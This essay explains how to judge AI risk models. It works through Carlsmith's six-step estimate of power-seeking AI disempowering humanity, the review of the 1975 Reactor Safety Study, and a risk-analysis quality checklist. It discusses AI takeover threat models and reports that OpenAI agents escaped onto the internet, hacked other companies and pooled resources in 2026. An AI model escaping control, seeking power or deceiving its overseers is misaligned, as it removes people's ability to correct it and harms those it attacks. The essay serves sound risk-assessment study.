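# How to Judge the Quality of AI Risk Models

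## What an AI risk model is and what judging one means

An AI risk model is a structured account of how AI could lead to serious harm. Some estimate a probability, while others use only words. The harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to humanity losing control of AI systems. Researchers, AI companies and regulators use these models to decide which dangers deserve attention and how much risk is too much.

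AI developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. But as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the Code does not define the phrase, and experts have not agreed on a definition either. There is therefore no official standard for judging a published risk model.

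*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (a source of risk) to a harm (the bad outcome). Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps, using numbers where the evidence allows and grades like "low" or "high" otherwise. Plenty of published material contains only part of this. For example, a developer that reports its system's score on a hacking test has measured one input to a risk model but hasn't estimated how often people will be hacked or how severe the harm will be.

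The numerical inputs to a risk model are its parameters. Its structure is the choice of events and factors, together with the rule for combining them. If a burglar has to get past a gate and a dog, the chance of getting past each is a parameter, and the fact that the burglar needs both is structure. Two people can share a structure and disagree about every parameter. They can also agree about the gate and the dog and still reach different answers, because one of them has noticed the back door. ("Model" is also the everyday word for an AI such as Claude or GPT, which is why Jackson and colleagues write "risk model" in full where they can.)

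Risk models come in several forms, any of which could describe the same hazard, such as an attacker using AI to black out a city. A chain of probabilities lists the steps the attacker must complete and multiplies their chances together. A fault tree starts from the blackout and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from the attacker's break-in and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it holds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables (the attacker's skill, the AI's abilities, the state of the grid's defences) and their dependencies, which gives the probability of each variable given the others. A written scenario describes the hazard as a story, usually without numbers. A recent example is *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an informal essay on the blog Windows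 on Theory.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Perhaps the best-known chain of probabilities in the field comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the constitution for its Claude models, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

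The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. "Strategically aware" means that this model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would do for it. Carlsmith sets out six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070.

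| Step | Probability, given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
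| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. This is a conjunctive model, meaning the harm occurs only if every step in the chain occurs.

Each probability in the middle column assumes that the earlier steps are true. The 40% at step 5 is Carlsmith's probability that AI would disempower humanity in a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. He gave only a 13.5% chance of reaching such a world, so his overall probability of disempowerment was much lower than 40%. The probabilities can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier steps. If he had estimated each step on its own, the product would be right only if the steps were independent,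 and they plainly are not.

Each of the six parameters is a judgement with some reasons behind it, not a measurement. At step 2, the 20% chance Carlsmith gave to the premise being false comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will handle most tasks, leaving little need for an AI that plans and understands power. At step 3, he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, and he was unsure how common successful deception by AI systems would be. Step 5 reflects the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he put at about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. He admitted that he hadn't thought very much about step 6. That admission helps readers who suspect that a future run by AI systems might turn out fine, because they know which estimate to challenge.

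Carlsmith asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". He also thought the product slightly underestimated the risk he had in mind, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps coming true. He would have added a percentage point or two for that.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate further, to more than 10%, without giving new values for the steps. The revision is therefore harder to examine than the original, because readers can't tell which step or steps he raised. His most recent stated view, from November 2025, is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't restricted to power-seeking AI, so it covers a broader set of outcomes than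 the six steps do and should not be plotted on the same line of a chart.

By Carlsmith's definition, step 1 has at least very largely happened, some four decades before the deadline. In 2021 he judged that the AI systems of the day lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post for the book of that name, reviews what AI agents have done since. Coding agents automated software tasks that take hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached a level of hacking ability that the post compares to a nation state's. Over the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet, broke into other companies' systems and worked together to acquire resources. Yudkowsky and colleagues write as campaigners, but the abilities they describe match the three parts of Carlsmith's definition fairly closely. Step 1 has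 not happened on the stricter threshold that Carlsmith said he personally favoured, which requires machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

This is less alarming than it may sound, because he deliberately set the bar for step 1 low enough to include systems that might pose no great threat even in large numbers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control, but that finding is about step 5, so it doesn't contradict step 1 coming true.

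Replacing the 65% with 100% and keeping the other values raises the 5% to 7.9%. This is only arithmetic on a 2021 model and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of present risk. Carlsmith chose the other five values for a world in which APS systems might arrive at any time up to 2070. If they arrive in the mid-2020s, there is far more time before 2070 for the later steps to happen, and also more time to fix things, so all five values would need rethinking.

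### Four questions that people run together

Whether a risk model is well made, whether its conclusion is true, whether a particular AI system is safe, and whether its developer has a good safety policy are four different questions, and evidence on one often does little to answer the others. Calling Carlsmith's report excellent, for example, does not imply that the risk really is 5%, that today's chatbots are dangerous, or that AI companies are behaving recklessly.

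In a public exchange in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He also believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system. Within a few sentences, he had combined a forecast, a judgment about the safety of existing systems and an assessment of his employer's preparations. Any one of these claims could be right even if the other two were wrong. The quoted posts don't contain a risk model, because they give no steps leading to the 10%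 figure.

Safety policy is the furthest from model quality because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Even if a perfect risk model put the danger at 1%, people would still have to decide whether 1% was tolerable. Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. Similarly, a reader could accept every number in Carlsmith's 2021 report and still reject the views in his 2025 post that Anthropic was good for the world on balance and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

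The most important confusion in judging risk models is between a well-made model and a true conclusion. Carlsmith and two reviewers of his report could all agree that his model was good, but at most one of them could be right about the number. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book mentioned above, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" and its estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Rohin Shah also admired the report, but his estimate was lower than Carlsmith's. Writing in the Alignment Newsletter, he put his own numbers into the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

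A poor model can reach a true conclusion. For example, someone in 2021 might have predicted, based on a few science-fiction films, that AI agents would be breaking into companies' computers within about five years. The prediction would have been correct, even though the films were no evidence for it.

A respectable model can also reach a false conclusion. Carlsmith remarks that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons by 2021, and more use of them, than actually happened. An analyst at the time could have argued for this from the military value of the bomb, the spread of the necessary knowledge and the lack of any treaty to stop it, with sensible estimates for each. The model would have been respectable by the standards of 1950, but its conclusion would have been false. The analyst could hardly be faulted for not allowing for restraint, because most of the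 evidence for it lay in the future.

### Why quality has to go by proxies

These distinctions matter less for many kinds of forecast, because results show which methods are good. If a weather forecaster says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them, and if it rains on seventy, something is wrong with the method. There is no such record for AI catastrophe. Gold (2026), a software engineer replying to Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. The spread of published opinion supports this objection. In the Axios collection, opinions range from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who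 gives 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Waiting to see what happens would not help much either. Suppose one risk model puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and another puts it at 40%, which is roughly what Carlsmith got when he put high-end values into his own six steps. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first model will have given that outcome a probability of 95% and the second 60%, so the evidence will favour the first by about 1.6 to 1. That is weaker than the evidence from a single toss of heads that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, which is 2 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence will favour the second model by 8 to 1, but few people will be able to use it.

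Risk models are also hard to judge because people publish them partly to prevent the harm. If a warning leads to rules that work, the catastrophe never comes, and it is then very hard to tell the good warning from a false alarm. Carlsmith also conceded that his six steps were too loosely worded to settle bets on. We can check parts of a model against evidence early, as has happened with step 1, but not the final number.

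So a reader has to judge the work by features they can check now, such as whether it is clear what the model covers, whether its assumptions are stated openly, and whether the answer holds up under reasonable changes to the inputs. These features are proxies, used because the reader can't wait to see whether the model was right, and a model that has all of them can still be wrong. Looking back on his team's research at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith described the underlying aim well: a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff should be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong.

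Gold would conclude from the missing track record that people should stop putting numbers on the risk. He is right that a senior researcher's figure sounds like expert measurement to most of the public, and splitting a guess into six smaller guesses does not make it a measurement. Carlsmith claimed only that his numbers communicated his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. The claim about disagreement has held up rather well. Shah could trace most of his difference from Carlsmith to being more optimistic about possible remedies, which the two of them could then debate. If Carlsmith had given just the overall figure of "more than 10%", Shah could only have replied with a number of his own.

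## General tests of a good risk analysis

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of having no track record in the 1970s. The public wanted to know how likely a power plant was to have a catastrophic accident, but no commercial reactor's core had yet melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the likelihood anyway. An independent panel then publicly critiqued the study in detail, and the panel's report shows how to review a risk model when nobody knows the true answer.

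### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

A 1957 government study had estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be but not how likely it was, because experts at the time did not think anyone could calculate the probability. WASH-1400 estimated both. Not everyone involved was confident it would work. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, which began the project, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

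The analysts broke the reactor down into parts whose failure rates they could find or estimate, such as valves and pumps. Then they used event trees and fault trees to combine those rates into a probability of core melt.

For example, suppose a cooling line has two valves side by side, so water stops flowing only if both fail closed. The two failures therefore feed into an AND gate. If each valve fails once in 1,000 occasions, independently of the other, both will fail once in a million. But one careless maintenance worker could shut both valves, so the true figure might be far higher. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it became one of the main points of dispute about WASH-1400.

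When the commission published the study, it announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year. Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary, and in 1977 the commission appointed a panel of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel included past critics and defenders of the study.

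Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the method and rejected the complaint that event and fault trees were fundamentally flawed, reasoning that the trees are "just an implementation of logic". They also defended the use of expert judgement where data ran out, noting that the final odds at a racetrack are only opinions and yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. They worried about judgements on events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. They wanted analysts to label such inputs clearly and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution. By that standard, most of Carlsmith's six parameters need extra caution.

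Lewis and colleagues were much more critical of the numbers. WASH-1400 gave its results an uncertainty factor of 5, meaning roughly that the true risk could be five times higher or lower than the estimate. They thought 5 was too small, although they could not calculate a better figure in the time available. In some places the analysts had derived an entire probability distribution from a few data points. They had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump control that had cut the calculated probability of one type of accident tenfold.

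The panel could not tell whether the final probability was too high or too low. The study left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. It also handled common cause failures poorly, which probably made reactors look safer than they were.

The calculation that annoyed the panel most was about control rods, which stop the nuclear chain reaction when they slide into the core. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They put the chance of a single rod failing at one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred causes all the rods to fail, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The analysts treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.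 The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times higher, and the analysts had no good reason to prefer one kind of average to the other.

Using the geometric mean here also means that a worse assumption can make the rods look more reliable. If the analysts had chosen an even less realistic lower bound, such as 10⁻¹⁶, their answer would have fallen to 10⁻¹¹, making the rods look a hundred times more reliable. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind". When theory is this uncertain and data are this scarce, they recommended giving usefully narrow bounds instead of a single number.

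The panel was just as blunt about a mistake that made reactors look more dangerous. The analysts had sorted accidents into categories and then "smoothed" the results by adding to each category 10% of the probability in its neighbours, which slightly raised the estimated overall risk. The panel called this "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. Criticising errors in both directions is good practice for a reviewer, since people tend to forgive errors they think are on the safe side.

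Reviewers who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed that WASH-1400's error bounds were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on critiques by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, concluded that the error bounds were too small by a factor of 13. It also concluded that the average risk was most likely 12 times too high, which the Lewis Committee had not been willing to say. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis replied "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

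The panel's other main complaints were about communication. It found the report so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check it, partly because the analysts often failed to say which numbers were data and which were opinion. The Executive Summary, the part that the public and policymakers read, played down both the consequences of an accident and the uncertainty about how likely one was. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been part of the report.

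The commission accepted all this in January 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to send the panel's review to every known recipient of WASH-1400 and to enclose the review with any copies of the study they handed out in future. But it let staff keep using event and fault trees to compare one accident sequence or design with another, and it wanted more of this work. Staff could not use the trees to calculate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem without adequate data.

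Ten weeks later, a valve that stuck open and several operator errors led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its main risk estimate was not.

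### The Society for Risk Analysis test

Few of the panel's complaints apply only to reactors. In *Analysis Quality Test Battery*, written for the Society for Risk Analysis, an international scholarly body, Lathrop, Roed and colleagues (2019) turned complaints of this kind into a list of questions for reviewing a risk analysis in any field. The society says they tried to think of every shortfall they had observed in practice, then wrote a question to catch each one. For example, they had seen a major model leave out a limit on a critical resource because including it would have been a lot of work. The omission significantly distorted the model's ranking of threats, and the analysts did not make that clear to the people using the ranking. The matching question is whether the analysts have listed their important assumptions and their implications in language that decision makers can understand.

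The 2019 version has 66 numbered items, some with several parts, in 15 categories from A to O.

| Category | Items | One thing the reviewer has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Framing and link to the decision | 10 | Does the analysis identify the decisions it supports? |
| B. Capturing the process that generates the risk | 5 | Does it deal with surprises that are not on its list of hazards? |
| C. Communication | 2 | Do analysts and decision makers both think they communicate adequately? |
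| D. Stakeholders | 1 | Would the people affected agree that the analysts consulted them properly? |
| E. Assumptions and scope | 3 | Can a decision maker see what the analysis assumes and leaves out? |
| F. Alternative courses of action | 1 | Did anyone look for options beyond the first few? |
| G. Basis of knowledge | 7 | Which inputs are measurements, and which are opinion or argument? |
| H. Data | 5 | Do the data agree with outside points of reference? |
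| I. Limits of the analysis | 3 | Does the arithmetic suit the kind of data that went into it? |
| J. Uncertainty | 17 | How uncertain is the result once all the sources of doubt are combined? |
| K. Alternative methods | 2 | Did the analysts consider other plausible methods? |
| L. Robustness and resilience | 2 | Do the recommended strategies allow for surprises? |
| M. Validation and documentation | 2 | Could a third party judge the model from its documents? |
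| N. Reporting | 5 | Who paid, and how much? |
| O. Budget and schedule | 1 | Did the analysts have enough time and money? |

Uncertainty takes up a quarter of the list because Lathrop and colleagues go through its sources one at a time: natural variation, limited data, expert judgement, disagreement among experts, the choice of scenarios, and the model itself. For each source, they ask whether the analysts have described the uncertainty in terms a decision maker can understand and shown what it means for the results or the decision. They then ask for one overall statement that combines these uncertainties, and they warn about "unsupported precision in results". WASH-1400 would have done badly on these tests because it did not carry some of its uncertainties, including the one about control rods, through to the final figure.

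Categories A, D and F deal with mistakes that calculation cannot fix. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* gives examples. Analysts in the 1970s compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering whether the country could slow the growth in demand for electricity. In Chester, Pennsylvania, state officials proposed to estimate the extra health risk from a new soil decontamination plant, but the residents already lived near two oil refineries and a waste incinerator and wanted to know the total risk. Even an accurate estimate for the new plant would not have answered their question.

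The Society for Risk Analysis adopted a longer version, the Risk Analysis Quality Test, in December 2019. The society's *A New Computer Tool to Evaluate Risk Analysis Quality* (2020) describes the test as 76 questions in 15 categories, which 19 authors developed over several years. A web tool to guide people through the questions and record their answers was then under development.

In the 2019 version, the analyst answers each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The analyst then summarizes the feature that justifies a "yes", or what the shortfall behind a "no" means for the decision. A "not applicable" needs a justification unless the reason is obvious, because anyone may challenge that answer.

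The *Risk Analysis Quality Test* has no pass mark. Lathrop and colleagues describe their aim as "full disclosure" and say that any real analysis, with a real budget and deadline, would have to answer "no" to some of the questions. Readers can use the answers to see which flaws an analysis has and consider how much they matter. On its page for the test, the Society for Risk Analysis insists that people use all the questions, but warns them not to treat successful completion as a definitive statement about an analysis's quality.

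### How scores can reverse a ranking

One question in category I is more technical than the rest and catches an easy mistake, which is doing arithmetic with ordinal scores. Ordinal scores give only an order, like finishing places in a race, and don't show how far apart the items are. Lathrop and colleagues had come across a major model whose builders asked experts for ordinal judgements of probability, multiplied pairs of these scores, added up the products and displayed the totals in bar charts. When analysts rescaled the original scores in ways that kept their order, the ranking of some bars changed.

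For example, suppose a power company wants to know whether hacking or sabotage is more likely to cause a blackout. Each threat has two routes, and on each route somebody has to attempt the attack and then succeed. Experts grade the likelihood of each step as low, medium or high. For hacking, they grade the attempt high and success low on both routes. For sabotage, they grade both steps medium on one route and both low on the other. The company multiplies the two scores on each route, then adds the results for each threat.

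| Scores for low, medium, high | Hacking | Sabotage | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (3 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 6 | (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5 | Hacking |
| 1, 3, 4 | (4 × 1) + (4 × 1) = 8 | (3 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 10 | Sabotage |

Both sets of scores match what the experts said, which is only that low is below medium and medium is below high. But multiplication also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and whoever chose the scores set those sizes.

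The true ranking depends on what the experts meant by "low", "medium" and "high". If they meant 5%, 20% and 80%, hacking comes to about 8% and sabotage to about 4%. If they meant 1%, 30% and 60%, hacking comes to about 1% and sabotage to about 9%. The company can find out only by asking the experts for probabilities. If it has to work with grades, it can at least try several scales and see whether the order holds. Sabotage could not come out ahead on any scale if hacking's grades were at least as high on every step. The same error can occur in AI risk models that grade likelihood and severity as "low" or "high" and then combine the grades by arithmetic.

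### Trials of the test, and the paperwork objection

The published trials suggest that the test is good at finding faults. *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality* (2024), by Lathrop, Dikmen and two colleagues, describes using the 76 questions to evaluate the reporting of risk analysis in a large project, suggest better ways to describe risk, and help an organisation build a culture of risk awareness. It concludes that having an explicit process for judging quality can itself improve quality. That is plausible, but all four of them helped to write the test. These three uses also don't show that analyses with better answers make better predictions.

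In a more combative example from food safety, Coleman, Oscar and colleagues (2023) report in *Suppression of pathogens in properly refrigerated raw milk* that two government microbial risk assessments failed most or all of the questions. Among other complaints, they say US agencies assumed that the bacterium *Listeria* grows equally fast in raw and pasteurised milk, even though the agencies had pooled data in which it grew nearly five times faster in pasteurised milk, as they documented in an appendix. The criticism is fair, and the test should catch problems like this. But the Raw Milk Institute commissioned the laboratory study in the paper, so readers have good reason to check the criticisms themselves. The test also has no pass mark, so "failed" is an odd word to use. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Risk Analysis Quality Test (RAQT) and Two Applications to Microbial Risk Analysis* (2022),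 a workshop announcement, describes shortfalls as opportunities to improve.

People seem to find it hard not to score the test. *Assessing the quality of our risk management activities* (2024), a blog post by someone in the pharmaceutical industry, turns it into grades from 1 to 4 and gives many of the criteria weights. Weights are useful only for multiplying by the grades and adding up the results, which is the mistake described above. The post also adds alignment with organisational goals as a criterion, with full marks for "perfect alignment between the analysis and broader organizational objectives". This seems unwise, because an analyst sometimes has to tell an organisation that its objectives are dangerous.

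A more basic objection is that a long checklist rewards paperwork, because an organisation could answer every question and still understand the risks no better. Lathrop and colleagues anticipated complaints about length, and reply that a conscientious reviewer can finish in a reasonable time, that many of the questions will not apply to any given analysis, and that it is indefensible to skip some because answering them all would be "too difficult". This is a decent answer to complaints about the amount of work, but it does not address the objection about paperwork.

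WASH-1400 shows that the worry is reasonable. The commission received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft and announced that it had carefully considered them all. On that basis, an analyst could have answered "yes" to the question about checking for outside knowledge, but Lewis and colleagues found that the study team had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms.

The test provides a written explanation after each answer, which an outsider can check and dispute. Its creators admit that they depend on reviewers to apply the questions responsibly. The analyst is usually the wrong person to make the final judgment, particularly after a "no". Someone then has to decide how much the shortfall matters, and the analyst has the most to gain from playing it down.

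### Four answers for Carlsmith's model

Here is how a reviewer might answer four of the questions for Carlsmith's 2021 model.

| Question | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A2. Does the analysis identify the decisions it supports? | No | Carlsmith estimates a probability and does not compare policies. A government cannot tell from the 5% how far any particular law would reduce it. |
| G1. Is the basis of each input clear? | Yes | All six parameters are one person's judgements, supported by argument. None is a measurement or the combined view of a panel of experts. |
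| I3. Does the arithmetic suit the inputs? | Yes | The inputs are probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is legitimate. |
| L2. Do the recommended strategies allow for surprises? | Not applicable | The model estimates a risk and recommends no strategy for managing it. |

The "no" on A2 is a minor criticism, because Carlsmith was examining an argument, not advising on a particular law. It is still useful to a legislator who hoped to base a law on the 5% estimate. The "yes" on I3 means less than it may seem, because I3 covers only the multiplication. The answer would be "yes" even if all six probabilities were absurd.

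Question M2 is whether a third party could judge a model from its documents. Carlsmith's May 2022 revision would get a "no" because it gave no new values for the steps.

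## Clear scope and the question a model answers

Before checking a model's inputs or arithmetic, a reviewer needs to know what question the modeller was trying to answer. "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" is too vague to answer with a number until the modeller specifies what harm counts, which causes are included, what period the estimate covers, what conditions it assumes, and whether it measures the total risk or only the risk that AI adds.

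### The parts of a scope

The word "catastrophe" does little to specify how much harm a model covers. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues note. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three of the worst outcomes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live on in comfort with no say over the future. They warn that avoiding one of these doesn't show that humanity has avoided the others.

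Risk models often include fewer causes than a reader would guess. Chin lists six commonly discussed kinds of catastrophic AI risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. AI developers' tests of dangerous capabilities typically cover only weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin adds that writers often neglect second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. A developer's combined results for the three tested risks could therefore leave out much of the total risk from AI.

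The period an estimate covers matters more than it seems to. Carlsmith's 5% covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, or about 0.1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. On the same assumption, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is more than 1% a year. His overall figure is about twice Carlsmith's, but his yearly figure is about ten times as high. The yearly figures aren't literal estimates, because the danger surely depends on which AI systems exist in a given year. Hubinger was also counting a narrower harm, the death of all humans.

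Suppose fraudsters steal $10 million a year from a bank's customers without AI and would steal $13 million with it. The total risk is $13 million and the added risk from AI is $3 million. The bank needs the total to set its security budget, while a regulator worried about the AI needs the added risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that baselines like this $10 million will become harder to find as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers may then have to recruit people and measure how much AI helps them. In Carlsmith's model, the total and added risk are the same, because AI systems can't seize power in a world without AI.

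### Scope is different from assumptions

Scope decisions differ from assumptions in that they can be unhelpful but not false. Carlsmith made a scope decision when he left out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, so a dictator using AI to take over the world in 2040 would not count against Carlsmith's estimate. He also assumed that people would, by default, refuse to let AI systems keep any power they had gained through misaligned behaviour. If people turned out to be willing to let them keep some, that assumption would be false and step 5 might need a different number.

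Lathrop and colleagues ask about assumptions and scope boundaries in separate questions for this reason, though they allow that it may be best to treat some boundaries as assumptions. People also confuse the two when they quote a figure without its scope. A journalist who reports Carlsmith's 5% as "the risk from AI" implicitly assumes that the causes Carlsmith left out add no risk.

### One set of beliefs, several numbers

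Changing a model's scope can change its estimate even if nobody's beliefs change. The probability of a catastrophe given some condition is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the condition. Carlsmith's model puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 5.14%. The catastrophe can happen only if it becomes feasible to build the relevant AI systems (APS systems) by 2070, which he put at 65%, so its probability given feasibility is 5.14% ÷ 0.65 ≈ 7.9%. If there are also strong incentives to build them, which he put at 80% given feasibility, the probability is 7.9% ÷ 0.80 ≈ 9.9%.

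By the same division, the probability is about 25% given the first three steps and 38% given the first four. Someone could therefore quote Carlsmith's 2021 report as putting the risk at 5%, 10%, 25% or 38%, and each figure would correctly answer a different question.

The exact question matters when people compare estimates. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the risk from losing control of AI at 15%, which was the personal estimate of Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes. That was three times Carlsmith's estimate, but Beckstead and Carlsmith had asked different questions.

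| Part of the question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Beckstead, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | None | Someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | 2070 | None |
| Technology | Systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would |
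| Route | Power-seeking AI, by way of all six steps | Any loss of control of AGI |
| Estimate | 5% | 15% |

The harms are much the same. The treatment of misuse is also similar, because the Future Fund listed the concentration of power in human hands as a separate problem. Oddly, Beckstead's definition of AGI would also count any AI system that caused human extinction, whatever jobs it could do.

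Adjusting Carlsmith's figure for Beckstead's condition gives roughly 7.9% or 9.9%, and it isn't obvious which is closer. Beckstead imagined companies run entirely by AI. This favours 9.9%, because running a company would seem to need systems that plan and understand power. But he allowed a different program for each job, so a patchwork of specialised systems might qualify as AGI. That would favour 7.9%, because the possibility of such a patchwork was Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems. Removing the 2070 deadline would raise the figure further, but Carlsmith didn't estimate by how much.

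The conversion also works in the other direction. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, so his figure for 2070 should lie between those. Multiplying by his 15% chance of catastrophe given AGI yields a 3% to 9% probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and eventually leads to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% falls inside that range. Beckstead called Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps "pretty reasonable", though he thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. Much of the threefold gap between their estimates may therefore have come from answering different questions.

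By the time of the contest, Carlsmith had also raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he still gave APS systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070, his estimate assuming they are feasible by then would be more than 15%. He may therefore have been at least as worried as Beckstead, despite his lower headline figure.

The Future Fund offered $500,000 for new work that lowered its estimate from 15% to 7%. Carlsmith's 5% could have misled an entrant, because it is below 7% but both converted figures are above 7%.

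### Why a partial model gives a low total

A risk model can miss a lot even within its stated scope. Carlsmith's six steps leave out a developer who builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, and power-seeking AI that doesn't meet his definition of an APS system. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound.

The problem is worse for models built from a few scenarios. AI could cause harm in far more ways than anyone can model, so modellers choose only some of them. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 expert workshop, suggest that many current methods may therefore produce something close to a lower bound on the risk. They know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attack methods. Modellers of loss of control have no past cases to work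 from.

Leaving out routes lowers a total, but the estimates for the included routes could be too high and cancel out that error, so the total isn't necessarily a lower bound. Rohin Shah got a lower figure than Carlsmith from the same six steps.

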